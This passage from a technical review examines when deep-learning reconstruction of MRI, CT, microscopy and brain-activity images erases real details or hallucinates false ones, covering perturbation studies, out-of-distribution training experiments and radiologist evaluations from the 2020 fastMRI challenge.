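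### A bird, a logo and a distorted ellipse

In the January 2020 version of *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues tested an FBPConvNet, the design behind Ell 50, that had been trained only on ellipses. They gave it an image of ellipses with a bird and the logo of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) added. The network completely washed out the added detail. It also distorted the ellipse directly above, even though this was a shape it had learned to reconstruct.

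They found the distorted ellipse troubling because a missing training example cannot explain it. There are two plausible explanations. In a filtered back projection from few views, the bird and logo cause streaks across nearby objects, which may have made the part of the rough image containing the ellipse unlike anything in the training set. A U-Net also computes each output pixel from a wide area of its input, so an unfamiliar object can affect the result some distance away. A linear method would have reconstructed the ellipse as usual and added the streaks on top, but a network's response to two objects together can differ from the sum of its responses to each.

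Researchers who measure the error only inside the inserted detail will therefore miss damage to the structures beside it. The example is a single image, so it shows that such damage can happen but not how often.

### Searching for the weaknesses of both kinds of method

Antun and colleagues designed each perturbation to mislead a network and then applied the same perturbation to sparse regularisation, which performed well. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a fair comparison must also design perturbations against the classical method, since it may have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. They trained more than 25 networks and searched for the worst perturbation for each. They did the same for total-variation minimisation, a classical method that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the two-pixel example.

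This kind of search requires calculating how the output changes with each measurement. Standard software does this automatically for a network. Total-variation minimisation has no formula to differentiate, because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem. Genzel and colleagues therefore wrote out the solver's steps as layers of a network and differentiated through them.

They ran the comparison on several problems of increasing realism:

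- One-dimensional signals of 256 values, reconstructed from 100 random measurements, and handwritten digits of 784 pixels, reconstructed from 300.
- Images of ellipses with 65,536 pixels, reconstructed either from 10,941 Fourier coefficients or from 60 CT views.
- Knee scans with 102,400 pixels, reconstructed from 17,178 Fourier coefficients. These came from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data from New York University.

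In every setting, they found that the networks were at least as robust as total-variation minimisation. Perturbations of up to 3% of the size of the measurements for ellipses in the MRI setting, and up to 1% in CT, caused almost no visible error in the networks' output. With ordinary random noise at medium or high levels, the networks did better than total-variation minimisation.

The strongest perturbations made the networks produce false ellipses. The same ellipses appeared when Genzel and colleagues applied total-variation minimisation, which is not trained on images, to the perturbed measurements they had designed for one of the networks. The search for perturbations had in effect added ellipses to the measurements, and the network reconstructed them rather than inventing them. On knee scans, strong perturbations produced small vessel-like structures in the fat around the edge, but the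 central region, where a doctor would look, was largely unaffected.

They also identified a likely reason for some of the earlier failures. When they trained an unrolled network on noiseless measurements, its error rose sharply at perturbations of about 15%, and adding random noise during training prevented this. They observed that the earlier study did not seem to have included noise in training. Missing noise cannot explain all the failures, because AUTOMAP was still very sensitive even though Antun and colleagues list it as having noise in its training measurements.

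The pattern of measurements also mattered. In one experiment, Genzel and colleagues replaced a radial pattern with the parallel lines used in fastMRI's public competition. Both the classical method and the network became more vulnerable, even though the scan collected about 23% of the coefficients instead of 17%. Parallel lines leave larger gaps in one direction, which brings some vertical features close to the null space.

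This is good evidence that networks need not be unusually sensitive to noise, but it says little about whether they can reconstruct an unfamiliar detail such as the bird. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so a network trained on ellipses was tested only on ellipses. A stable network can also erase an unfamiliar detail, as the network that averages two pixels does. Genzel and colleagues acknowledged that their error measure can fail to reflect small visible faults, and that even the winning networks in the fastMRI competition had missed tiny, rare abnormalities. Some of those abnormalities may have been lost in the measurements.

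### Small features in real knee scans

The other reply came closer to the question of lost details. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four methods on fastMRI data at fourfold acceleration:

- VarNet, an unrolled network that was then the best available on this data.
- A U-Net that cleans up a rough reconstruction.
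- Sparse regularisation with wavelets.
- ConvDecoder, an untrained network. It starts with random parameters and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements of the one scan at hand. It uses no example images, and its structure alone favours some pictures over others.

Darestani and colleagues first repeated the comparison of designed perturbations, using 10 knee images and perturbations up to 8% the size of the measurements. Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. A perturbation designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on sparse regularisation, and vice versa, which explains how sparse regularisation could have looked immune in the original study. They declined to rank the methods by sensitivity, because a search may fail to find a method's worst perturbation.

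Darestani and colleagues then measured how well each method recovered real abnormalities. They used 22 fastMRI knee images in which researchers working on a remedy for erased details had already marked small features, and calculated the mean squared error within each marked region alone. VarNet had the smallest error, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and sparse regularisation. The methods ranked in the same order for overall image quality, and the team found a linear relationship between overall quality and error in the marked regions.

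A feature of 3 by 3 pixels takes up 9 of the 102,400 pixels in a knee image, less than 0.01%, so a method could lose it with almost no effect on its overall score. On these scans, however, the method with the best overall score also reproduced the small features best. Sparse regularisation, the benchmark in the test with letters, reproduced them worst.

The small, medically relevant features in the 22 images may have been similar to features in the training set. The images came from the same collection as the training images, and nothing in the design ensured that the training set lacked similar abnormalities. Squared error is also an imperfect guide to what a radiologist would see. If a lesion is brighter than its surroundings by 1 and a method reproduces it at half that contrast, the mean squared error is 0.25. A reconstruction with the right contrast and random errors of 0.5 in each pixel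 has the same mean squared error, although the first lesion looks faint and the second looks grainy.

### Bright squares reverse the ranking

Darestani and colleagues also inserted an artificial detail, a 3 by 3 square filled with the brightest value in the image. They moved it across the image and measured how well each method reconstructed it at each position. VarNet, which had learned from examples, and sparse regularisation, which had not, both did worse when the square was in a dark region. Training therefore cannot be the only reason that recovery depends on position.

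ConvDecoder's errors were instead scattered at random over the image. Darestani and colleagues traced this to how they chose its result. They ran many rounds of fitting and kept the one that agreed best with the measurements overall, but the small square had not always formed by that round. Even a method that uses no training set can therefore lose a detail.

Darestani and colleagues compared the methods numerically by placing squares 2 to 5 pixels wide at random positions, repeating the test 100 times for each method. ConvDecoder did best at every size, and VarNet did much worse, whereas VarNet had come first on real abnormalities. They concluded that artificial features may be unsuitable for this purpose, or that researchers need to construct them more carefully.

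Another explanation fits the results equally well. The fastMRI training images would not normally contain maximally bright squares, but they may well have contained abnormalities like the 22 marked ones. Training would then help a network reconstruct small features that resemble its training images and hurt it on those that don't, while ConvDecoder, which has no training images, would be unaffected. If so, the squares revealed a weakness of learning from examples that the real abnormalities did not, because similar abnormalities were in the training images. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the squares also differ from the abnormalities in brightness and shape.

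### Changes of scanner and anatomy

The same study tested cases where the whole image, not just one detail, differs from the training set. It scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern with a reference image and equals 1 for a perfect match.

The first shift was from fastMRI knees to 18 knee volumes that Stanford researchers had collected with a different technique. All the methods, including the untrained ones, got worse by a similar amount, and those that had done best on fastMRI generally still did best. Darestani and colleagues were surprised that the untrained methods declined about as much as the trained ones, because untrained methods depend on the original data only through a few settings, such as the regulariser weight λ. Part of the explanation may be that the Stanford images were harder for any method to reconstruct,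 since their slices were 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm and therefore noisier.

The Stanford measurements had a different resolution, which affected VarNet in particular, so the researchers manually corrected the data before testing it. A hospital that used VarNet on such scans without this correction would have seen a larger drop in performance.

Switching the training data between knees and brains gives a cleaner comparison because the test images stay the same. Darestani and colleagues reconstructed 100 brain images with methods trained or tuned on brains, then with methods trained or tuned on knees. They also did the reverse with 100 knee images. The wrong anatomy reduced the average scores of all the methods by similar amounts, but the kind of error differed. On some brain images, the knee-trained VarNet and U-Net left in structures' ghost copies that they would normally have removed.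 Sparse regularisation left ghosts whichever data it was tuned on, and ConvDecoder was more stable.

Finally, they selected the 100 of 995 knee images that a fifth network had reconstructed worst. All four methods, trained or not, also did worse on these images. Compared with an average knee image, these images had more of their content in the fine stripes that an accelerated scan mostly skips. So the difficulty came largely from the measurements, and better training could have removed only part of it.

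These results are evidence against the idea that trained networks perform far worse on new data while classical methods perform as well as before. They are weaker evidence about erased details, because the scores are averages over whole images.

### From letters to lesions

Antun and colleagues argued that a network that recovers their symbols will probably recover other details of the same size, and that one that fails on the symbols will probably fail on other details too. However, VarNet did badly on the bright squares but best on the real abnormalities. This suggests that failure on artificial details is a poor predictor of failure on real ones, and that details of similar size can differ in how hard they are to reconstruct.

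Letters are easier to reconstruct than lesions in one respect, because they can have much higher contrast. For a linear scanner, a lesion with the same shape as a symbol but a tenth of its contrast produces a tenth of the signal, which noise may hide. Deep MRI's success with bold symbols therefore doesn't guarantee success with faint tumours. Letters are also harder in one respect, because their sharp corners and straight strokes look nothing like tissue, whereas most lesions share some texture and shape with the training images. A network that removes letters might therefore keep a lesion. It might also turn the lesion into normal-looking tissue, an error that is harder to spot than a smudged letter.

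The choice of networks also limits the conclusion. The two most dramatic losses, of the letters and the bird, involved the same architecture trained only on ellipses, and nobody would use such a network on patients. Antun and colleagues trained DAGAN themselves because its weights were not available. They also trained MRI-VN, using 15% of the measurements instead of the 25% and 33% its designers had used, which made its task harder. None of these experiments tested a diffusion model.

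Public accounts went further than the evidence. A statement from the University of Cambridge described the errors as widespread across different types of network. In it, Anders Hansen, who co-led the research, said the team had developed the test to verify a thesis that deep learning would be "universally unstable in medical imaging". The team's own results rule out a universal claim about inserted details, because Deep MRI and AUTOMAP both kept them. In the preprint, however, the researchers wrote that they had tested too few networks to draw a conclusion about all architectures, and that only large statistical tests could show how rare the failures are.

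Two conclusions hold despite these objections, because each needs only one clear case. A trained network can discard a detail that its measurements recorded, as Ell 50 did, or preserve a detail unlike anything in its training images, as Deep MRI did. Estimating how often a medical network erases a lesion would require realistic lesions that were recorded in the measurements but demonstrably absent from the training images. The letters were certainly absent from the training images but weren't realistic, and the training images may have included abnormalities like the real ones in the knee scans.

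## Experiments that leave a kind of image out of training

A researcher can remove every image of one kind, such as tumours, digits or faces, from the training set and then test the network on that kind. The test images are then certain to be unfamiliar, but they can still be realistic, unlike scans with letters pasted onto them. The researcher can also put the missing images back, retrain the network and see whether the errors disappear.

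### Varying the share of tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to translate FLAIR MRI images into T1-weighted ones. The two types show the same slice of brain at different scanner settings, so a given tissue differs in brightness between them. This task raises the same question as reconstruction from raw measurements, although its input is already an image. Tumours are visible in the FLAIR images, so a network that leaves one out of the T1-weighted image has discarded something in its input.

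The data were 1,700 slices of synthetic brain MRI, half of them with tumours. Cohen, Luck and Honari kept 300 slices for testing and built training sets from the rest, raising the share of tumour images from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They trained three kinds of network at each step, 33 networks in all:

- The L1 network learned from matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 images. Its training minimised the average absolute error per pixel.
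- The conditional GAN also learned from matched pairs, but with a second network, the discriminator, which saw a FLAIR image together with a T1 image and tried to tell whether the T1 image was real or translated. Training rewarded translations that fooled it.
- CycleGAN learned from unmatched images. Its discriminator saw only T1 images, real or translated. A further network translated each result back to FLAIR, and training penalised any difference from the original.

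For CycleGAN, half of the FLAIR images always had tumours, and only the share of T1 images with tumours changed. The other two models used paired images, so the share changed for both T1 and FLAIR. A small classifier, rather than a doctor, decided whether each translated image contained a tumour.

CycleGAN removed tumours from images of patients who had them when all its T1 examples were healthy, and added tumours to images of healthy brains when all the examples had tumours. Between these extremes, as the share of T1 examples with tumours rose, the classifier labelled a larger proportion of the translated images as having a tumour. The labels for the conditional GAN's images changed less, although its pixel errors varied with the share. In sample images from both methods, the tumour gradually appeared and grew as the share increased.

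Both errors come from training against the discriminator. Suppose that half the FLAIR images have tumours but only one in ten of the T1 examples does. If the translation preserved every tumour, the discriminator could do better than chance by treating a tumour as a sign that the image was translated. Training would then penalise tumours until only one in ten translated images had one, which means removing four out of every five. If nine in ten of the T1 examples had tumours, matching that rate would mean adding a tumour to four out of every five healthy brains.

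At the extremes, the penalty has no upper limit. For a given image, the best discriminator estimates the probability that it is real as

p / (p + q)

where p is how often such an image occurs among the real T1 examples and q is how often it occurs among the translated ones. If no real example has a tumour, p is zero for every image with one. The translating network's loss is the negative logarithm of this estimate, so it grows without bound.

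The translation back to FLAIR should discourage such changes, since a missing tumour would be hard to restore. But Cohen, Luck and Honari point out that it gives no guarantee, because the network can encode the information needed to translate the image back in the translated image itself. A tumour could therefore disappear from view and still reappear in the second translation.

The L1 network is a cleaner test of what happens when tumours are absent from training, because at 0% its training data contained none, whereas CycleGAN's inputs always included them. The L1 network made large errors on tumours at 0% but was the most consistent of the three at other shares. At 100%, it translated healthy brains well, although it had trained on none. Cohen, Luck and Honari attribute this to the healthy tissue that surrounds every tumour. A training set can therefore lack a kind of image but still contain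 all the tissue that such an image shows.

Cohen, Luck and Honari exaggerated the problem on purpose and describe their main example as a caricature. The classifier was right on only 80% of the test images, so small changes in its counts mean little. It also missed some of the damage, labelling all 33 translations correctly in several cases where the tumour had visibly shrunk or grown. The researchers advised against showing such images to doctors for diagnosis without tools to verify the translation, but they had no objection to using the images as extra training data for other networks.

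### Digits that no training image showed

The L1 network failed on a class it had never seen, but Iagaru and colleagues found a case where a network succeeded. They used MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They removed every 1, 3 and 4 from the training images and trained a network to restore the other seven digits from blurred 12-by-12-pixel versions. The network had to work out 784 pixel values from 144, so the null space had at least 640 dimensions.

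They trained the same design once without noise and twice with random noise added to the small images. The noise had a typical total size of 0.3 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Both were negligible compared with the size of an image, but the most similar small images in the collection were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the noise could make two different digits indistinguishable.

Iagaru and colleagues then inspected by eye the results for the first 100 test images, which included all ten digits. The network trained without noise reconstructed them almost perfectly and produced no hallucinations, even for the three missing digits. With noise of 0.3, some reconstructions contained false details, and with noise of 0.6 the false details were more common and worse. The researchers considered some cases ambiguous.

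In the clearest example, the network trained with noise of 0.6 turned a 4 into a 9. The 9 was consistent with the small image, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Iagaru and colleagues then shrank the false 9, made 50 copies with different noise, and ran the network on each. It reconstructed the 9 correctly every time. This fits their theorem that a method which is too accurate on one image must fail on another with nearly the same measurements.

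They also applied their definition of detail transfer, measuring the average difference per pixel over the region where the two digits differed. The 4 and the 9 were 0.90 apart, and the definition held for thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90. For a 7 that the network reconstructed well, it held from 0.17 to 0.37. The definition alone therefore does not separate a wrong digit from small errors in a correct one, so someone has to decide how large a difference matters. The theorem that gives necessary and sufficient conditions does not cover the 4, because it requires a threshold of no more than half the distance between the digits, or 0.45 here.

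Leaving digits out of the training set was not enough to make reconstruction fail, possibly because the missing digits share parts with the others. A 3 has curves like those of an 8, and a 4 has strokes like those of a 7 or a 9. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so it can learn to sharpen a stroke without learning which digit it belongs to. A tumour on a brain scan has less in common with other structures, although its edges may resemble other edges.

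Because all three networks lacked the same digits and only the noise varied, the experiment does not show how much the missing digits contributed to the errors in the noisy cases. A network trained on all ten digits would presumably also confuse some blurred 4s with 9s, but it would sometimes make the opposite mistake. A network trained without 4s would be biased toward the 9 in every such case.

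### Why noise gives the training set more influence

The two-pixel example shows how noise and missing training images combine. The detail is the contrast between the pixels, which is 4 in the true image (5,1). Suppose that the training images now have slightly unequal pixels, with contrasts that average zero and have a typical size of τ. Suppose too that the instrument measures the contrast with noise of typical size σ. The linear method with the smallest average squared error on the training images multiplies the measured contrast by

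τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If there is no noise, the factor is 1 and the method returns the full contrast of 4, even if the typical training contrast was only 0.1, so that nothing like (5,1) appeared in training. With the same training contrast and noise of 0.2, the factor falls to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and the method returns a contrast of only 0.8 because it has learned that large readings are usually noise.

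More varied training images reduce the effect. If the typical training contrast is 2 and the noise is the same, the factor is 4/4.04 and the method returns 3.96. If the instrument measures only the sum of the pixels, variety in the training set does not help, because the method has no contrast reading to multiply. A neural network is not linear and may behave badly on inputs far outside its training range, so it can do worse than this calculation suggests. Still, the calculation explains how the network in the digit experiment could reconstruct 4s without training on any when the measurements were exact, but not when they were noisy.

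### Training on digits or on photographs

Iagaru and colleagues held the training images fixed and varied the noise. Deng, Li and colleagues (2020) did the reverse in *On the interplay between physical and content priors in deep learning*, training one network design on two very different sets of images and comparing the results on the same measurements.

Their instrument images transparent objects, which delay light without absorbing it. Laser light passes through the object and travels some distance to a camera with no lens. The camera records only the brightness of the resulting pattern, and the network has to recover the delay at each point, called the phase. If the delays are small, each pattern of stripes in the object reaches the camera with its own gain:

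2 sin(πλz(u² + v²))

Here λ is the wavelength, z is the distance to the camera, and u and v are the numbers of stripes per unit length in each direction. The gain is zero at certain stripe widths, and those stripes belong to the null space. The gain changes sign each time it passes through zero, so light and dark stripes swap places in the camera image. The camera records the object well except for stripes with a gain near zero. The object and the camera image both had 256 by 256 pixels.

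The two training sets were MNIST and ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs of many subjects. Deng and colleagues tested both versions of the network on images from both collections, layouts of integrated circuits, and photographs of faces. They used simulated measurements and measurements from an optical bench, where a device imposed each image on a laser beam as a pattern of delays. They scored the results by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match. The scores below are for a distance of 150 mm.

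| Test images | Simulated, trained on ImageNet | Simulated, trained on MNIST | Optical, trained on ImageNet | Optical, trained on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.936 | 0.586 | 0.908 | 0.645 |
| MNIST digits | 0.988 | 0.9998 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Circuit layouts | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.736 |
| Faces | 0.980 | 0.747 | 0.951 | 0.805 |

The network trained on digits reconstructed digits better than the network trained on photographs, but it did worse on everything else. Its reconstructions of faces and photographs looked sparse and almost black-and-white, like handwriting. It came closest on circuit layouts, which, like digits, have flat areas with sharp edges. The network trained on photographs reconstructed digits and circuits without obvious distortion.

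Both versions of the network received the same camera images, but the one trained on photographs recovered facial features that the one trained on digits lost. The digit-trained network must therefore have discarded recorded information, much as the ellipse-trained network had washed out a bird. However, faces were not entirely new to the photograph-trained network, since ImageNet's photographs include people.

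Deng and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned the physics of the instrument or only how to clean up images. They used a star with 50 spokes that narrow towards the centre. In the camera image, the spokes break at certain distances from the centre, where the gain changes sign. A network that only sharpened edges would leave these breaks in place. The network trained on photographs joined the spokes correctly, although it blurred their finest parts. The network trained on digits did not join them correctly.

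### Measuring variety by entropy

To explain the difference, Deng and colleagues used Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. For one image, they counted the share of pixels p at each brightness level and computed

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum taken over all levels. An image of a single brightness has an entropy of 0 bits. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and an image that uses all 256 levels equally has 8 bits. In samples of 10,000 images, ImageNet averaged 7.19 bits and MNIST 1.07. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which is why their average is close to 1.

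Deng and colleagues argue that a network trained on low-entropy images can do well by imitating them, without learning much about how the instrument works. For example, if every training image had a single brightness, the network could score well by always producing flat images. Training images of random noise that used all levels equally would have no pattern to imitate, so the network would have to learn the physics. They therefore recommend a varied public collection such as ImageNet when there are too few images of the intended kind.

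The recommendation fits the results, but entropy is a doubtful explanation for them. Entropy depends only on how often each brightness occurs in an image, not where, so shuffling a photograph's pixels doesn't change its entropy. It is also calculated separately for each image, so a training set of 10,000 copies of one photograph could have the same average entropy as ImageNet despite having no variety.

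A clearer example is the two-pixel training set in which the first pixel is always five times as bright as the second. Each image has two different brightness levels in equal shares, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two pixels. Yet these images impose the rigid rule that turned (3,3) into (5,1).

Because the experiment used only two training sets, it also cannot separate the effect of entropy from the effects of other differences between handwriting and photographs, such as texture, the amount of empty background and the range of shapes. It does show that the choice of training images can determine whether a network uses the information in its measurements.

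### Reconstructing what a person saw

Reconstructing images from brain activity is harder because the measurements carry much less information. A volunteer looks at pictures in an MRI scanner, which records activity in thousands of small volumes of brain, called voxels. One model translates the activity into a list of numbers that describes the picture, and a generator turns those numbers into an image. Nobody has an exact forward operator for this process.

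*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that had produced strikingly realistic results: StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both make a rough image from the brain data, then refine it with a diffusion model guided by a prediction, also made from brain activity, of what a caption for the picture would say. The original tests of both methods used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans from people viewing photographs.

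Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the captions so that similar ones lay close together. They found a limited number of clusters, and the test pictures fell into the same clusters as the training pictures. A method could therefore do well by recognising a picture's cluster and generating a typical member of it.

They repeated the tests on Deeprecon, a data set designed to keep the categories of its training and test pictures separate. Deeprecon had no captions, so they paid crowdworkers to write five for each training picture. The two methods still produced realistic images, but these resembled the true pictures much less. Even for simple geometric shapes, the output was realistic but far from what the volunteer had seen.

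An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both data sets. It predicts from brain scans the responses that a picture would cause in an image-recognition network, then adjusts an image until it causes those responses. Its success means that the brain data contained information about the unfamiliar shapes, and that the two newer methods failed to use it. Those methods may also have done worse because Deeprecon is smaller than the Natural Scenes Dataset, but iCNN used the same scans.

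Shirakawa and colleagues partly attribute the failure to what they call output dimension collapse. The translation step in these methods is a linear regression, so its prediction is always a weighted sum of the training descriptions. If those descriptions form a few tight clusters, every prediction is close to a weighted sum of the cluster centres, whatever the brain activity. In the two-pixel example, any weighted sum of images such as (1,1) and (4,4) also has equal pixels, so the regression could never output (5,1). In simulations, predictions for new clusters improved as the training set included more clusters.

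More varied training would not fully solve the problem. Shirakawa and colleagues also found that the methods could not recover a picture even from its true description, with no brain data involved. A caption can identify a dog on a beach without specifying the dog's position or outline, so the diffusion model has to invent them.

Shirakawa and colleagues also showed how selection can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images for each test picture and presented the one most similar to the true picture. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between the brain data and what the volunteer saw. The best of five images still looked convincing, although the only remaining information about the true picture came from the selection. Ozcelik and VanRullen had not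 selected images this way, so the criticism does not apply to their results.

A method can recover new kinds of image even from poor measurements. Shirakawa and colleagues describe a study by Miyawaki and co-workers, who showed volunteers 400 random patterns of 10 by 10 black or white squares. From the scans, they trained separate models to predict the contrast at each location and then combined the predictions. The combined model could reconstruct crosses and letters of the alphabet, although the training patterns were random. The 400 training patterns were a negligible fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones.

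This result also counts against entropy as the explanation. A pattern of black and white squares has an entropy of at most 1 bit, slightly less than that of the average MNIST digit. But random patterns have no typical arrangement for a model to imitate, and a model that predicts each location separately can combine its predictions into arrangements it has never seen. Miyawaki and co-workers also tried to reconstruct much less detail than a photograph contains.

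### Information in the measurements and variety in training

| Experiment | Information in the input | Training images | Result on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR to T1, L1 network | Tumour visible | Brains without tumours | Large errors |
| Digits without noise | 144 exact values for 784 pixels | Seven of the ten digits | Nearly perfect |
| Digits with noise | The same values, blurred together for similar digits | Seven of the ten digits | Some false details |
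| Phase imaging | Most stripe patterns | Digits | Distorted, digit-like |
| Phase imaging | Most stripe patterns | Varied photographs | Mostly faithful |
| Brain activity, caption-guided | Limited and noisy | Photographs in a few clusters | Realistic but wrong |
| Brain activity, local contrast | Limited and noisy | Random patterns | Simple shapes recovered |

The digit and phase experiments support the firmest conclusions because only they change one factor while holding the other fixed. Noisier measurements caused more errors when the training images stayed the same, and more varied training images improved the results on unfamiliar kinds of image when the instrument stayed the same. The tasks and network designs in the other rows differ too much for a direct comparison. For example, the L1 network failed even though the tumour was clearly visible in its input, whereas the local-contrast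 models succeeded with much poorer data.

Networks can also fail on the kinds of image they were trained on. Gottschling and colleagues show two microscopy networks that produced realistic false structures from noiseless measurements of test images. One sharpened optical images to twice the normal resolution limit, and the other reconstructed fluorescence images from a twentieth of the usual measurements. They also quote a warning from microscopists that a network given an unknown specimen "can produce nonsensical results". The false structures in their examples were harder to reject than obvious nonsense, and a biologist could not have attributed them to an unusual specimen.

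The brain-activity experiments indirectly test diffusion models on a class missing from their training, because the diffusion models had learned from far more varied pictures than the brain data set contained. Only the translation step was limited to the narrower data. A direct test would train a diffusion model on a single class and use it, without adaptation, as a prior for another.

The two-pixel calculation illustrates what to expect from an ideal model. With a typical training contrast of 0.1 and noise of 0.2, its reconstructions of (5,1) would have an average contrast of 0.8, and separate runs would typically differ from that average by only 0.09. A user who ran the model many times to gauge its uncertainty would see the runs agree closely on a contrast of about 0.8, although the true contrast is 4. The measured contrast would still be about 4, so the reconstructions would typically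 miss it by about 16 times the typical noise.

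## Evidence from radiologists and clinical scanners

Clinical evidence is more realistic than tests with letters or digits because hospital scans contain real abnormalities, and the radiologists who read them know which errors would change a diagnosis. But researchers seldom know which abnormalities a product's training images contained, so they can rarely tell whether a missed lesion was of a kind absent from those images.

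### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes a public competition, held by New York University (NYU) and Facebook's AI research group, to reconstruct brain images from accelerated MRI scans. The organisers had 7,299 brain scans with a full set of Fourier coefficients. They held back 894 scans for the final evaluation, deleted most of the coefficients from these and gave entrants only the remaining coefficients.

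The competition had tracks for fourfold and eightfold acceleration. In a third track, called Transfer, entrants reconstructed fourfold accelerated scans from GE and Philips machines but could train their networks only on scans from Siemens machines at NYU. Eight groups made 19 submissions.

The organisers scored every submission by its structural similarity (SSIM) to the images from the full scans, then sent the best three in each track to six radiologists. A neuroradiologist chose six cases per track, with subtle abnormalities for the fourfold track and more obvious ones for the eightfold track. The abnormalities included tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. The Philips scans came from volunteers, so they showed minor signs of ageing instead of disease. The radiologists did not know which team had made which image. They ranked the three reconstructions of each case by how well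 each showed the abnormality, using the full-scan image as a reference.

| Track | Team | Average SSIM | Average rank (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| Fourfold | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| Fourfold | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| Eightfold | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| Eightfold | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Eightfold | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
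| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

AIRS Medical, a South Korean company, won every track. In 16 of the 18 cases, the reconstruction with the highest SSIM also got the best average rank. This agrees with the knee experiments, in which the method with the best overall score also reproduced small abnormalities best. SSIM was less useful when scores were close. The radiologists preferred Neurospin to ATB in both tracks where the two were compared, although ATB had a slightly higher SSIM.

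The radiologists also disagreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement among their rankings was 0.46 in the fourfold track, 0.39 in the eightfold track and 0.78 in Transfer. Muckley and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement in the first two tracks to the closeness of Neurospin and ATB.

Ranking three images identifies the best one but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. At fourfold acceleration, several radiologists saw little difference in how well the images showed the abnormalities. At eightfold acceleration and in the Transfer track, several said none of the images would be acceptable.

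### False vessels and a false cleft

The radiologists noticed false structures in all three tracks. At fourfold acceleration, Neurospin's network added a false blood vessel to the image of a patient with surgical staples. At eightfold acceleration, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and it blurred the edges of a mass outside the brain tissue. ResoNNance's network produced a structure that resembled either a large vessel or a sulcus, a groove in the brain's surface.

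Some networks turned an abnormality into a more normal structure, such as a sulcus or vessel. In at least one case, Muckley and colleagues believe that an early stage of a network created an artefact and later stages reshaped it into something like normal anatomy. The images with false structures had high SSIM scores. The organisers relied on the radiologists to notice such errors because they knew of no automatic way to detect them.

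Most of the submissions compared the image with the measurements through rounds of an unrolled algorithm. Neurospin's network ran 25 rounds and ATB's ran 10. These comparisons did not prevent the false structures, which may have lain mostly in the coefficients the scan skipped. Alternatively, the networks may not have reproduced the measurements exactly. The published results compare the reconstructions only with the full-scan images, so they do not show which explanation is right.

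It is also unclear whether anything in these patients was unfamiliar to the networks. The training scans came from ordinary clinical practice at NYU and probably included other patients who had undergone surgery. Metal distorts the scanner's magnetic field, which makes the usual forward operator inaccurate near a staple. Muckley and colleagues suggest that this distortion may have led to the false vessel. If so, the vessel would not count as a hallucination under Bhadra and colleagues' definition.

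The competition shows that realistic false structures can appear in highly ranked entries at fourfold acceleration, but not how often. Muckley and colleagues give examples rather than a count, and the radiologists reviewed only six cases in each track. A doctor reading a real accelerated scan would also lack the correct image that these radiologists had for comparison, and might accept a false vessel as genuine or fail to notice that a lesion was missing.

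### Data from other manufacturers' scanners

The Transfer track tested a distribution shift in the measurements. Scanners usually measure a wider area than the image needs, which is called oversampling. The Siemens and Philips files still contained the extra measurements, but the GE scanners had removed them before saving the data. Muckley and colleagues observed that this difference alone could lower a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 unless the entrants adjusted for it. The GE machines also used a different version of FLAIR.

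The radiologists scored artefacts from 1 (none) to 4 (unacceptable), where 3 meant that the artefacts would affect diagnosis. ResoNNance averaged 3.08 in this track. Its network did worse on the GE images than on the Philips ones, although both showed the same kind of anatomy. Much of the problem was a difference in file preparation, but a hospital that saw such images might suspect that its patients were too unlike the training set. VarNet had a similar weakness with Stanford's knee scans.

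All three tracks also simulated accelerated scans by deleting coefficients from complete ones. A real accelerated scan can differ from the simulation because the MRI signal fades during each series of readings, and the faster scan may take a given reading at a different moment. Muckley and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers repeat the tests with real accelerated scans before using these methods on patients.

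### Studies of commercial products

Hospitals now use commercial tools to reconstruct images from accelerated MRI scans, usually at twofold to fourfold acceleration. For a survey published in 2025, radiologists asked vendors for the peer-reviewed studies of their certified tools and collected 93, covering about 12,000 patients. Most of the studies compared real accelerated scans with standard ones, but 16 simulated the faster scan from a slower one, as the fastMRI organisers had done.

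| What the studies assessed | Tools from scanner manufacturers (82 studies) | Independent tools (11 studies) | All (93 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the image, judged by eye | 77 | 10 | 87 |
| Signal or contrast relative to noise, in a large region | 77 | 7 | 84 |
| Small lesions, in a separate analysis | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| No separate analysis of small lesions | 28 | 1 | 29 |
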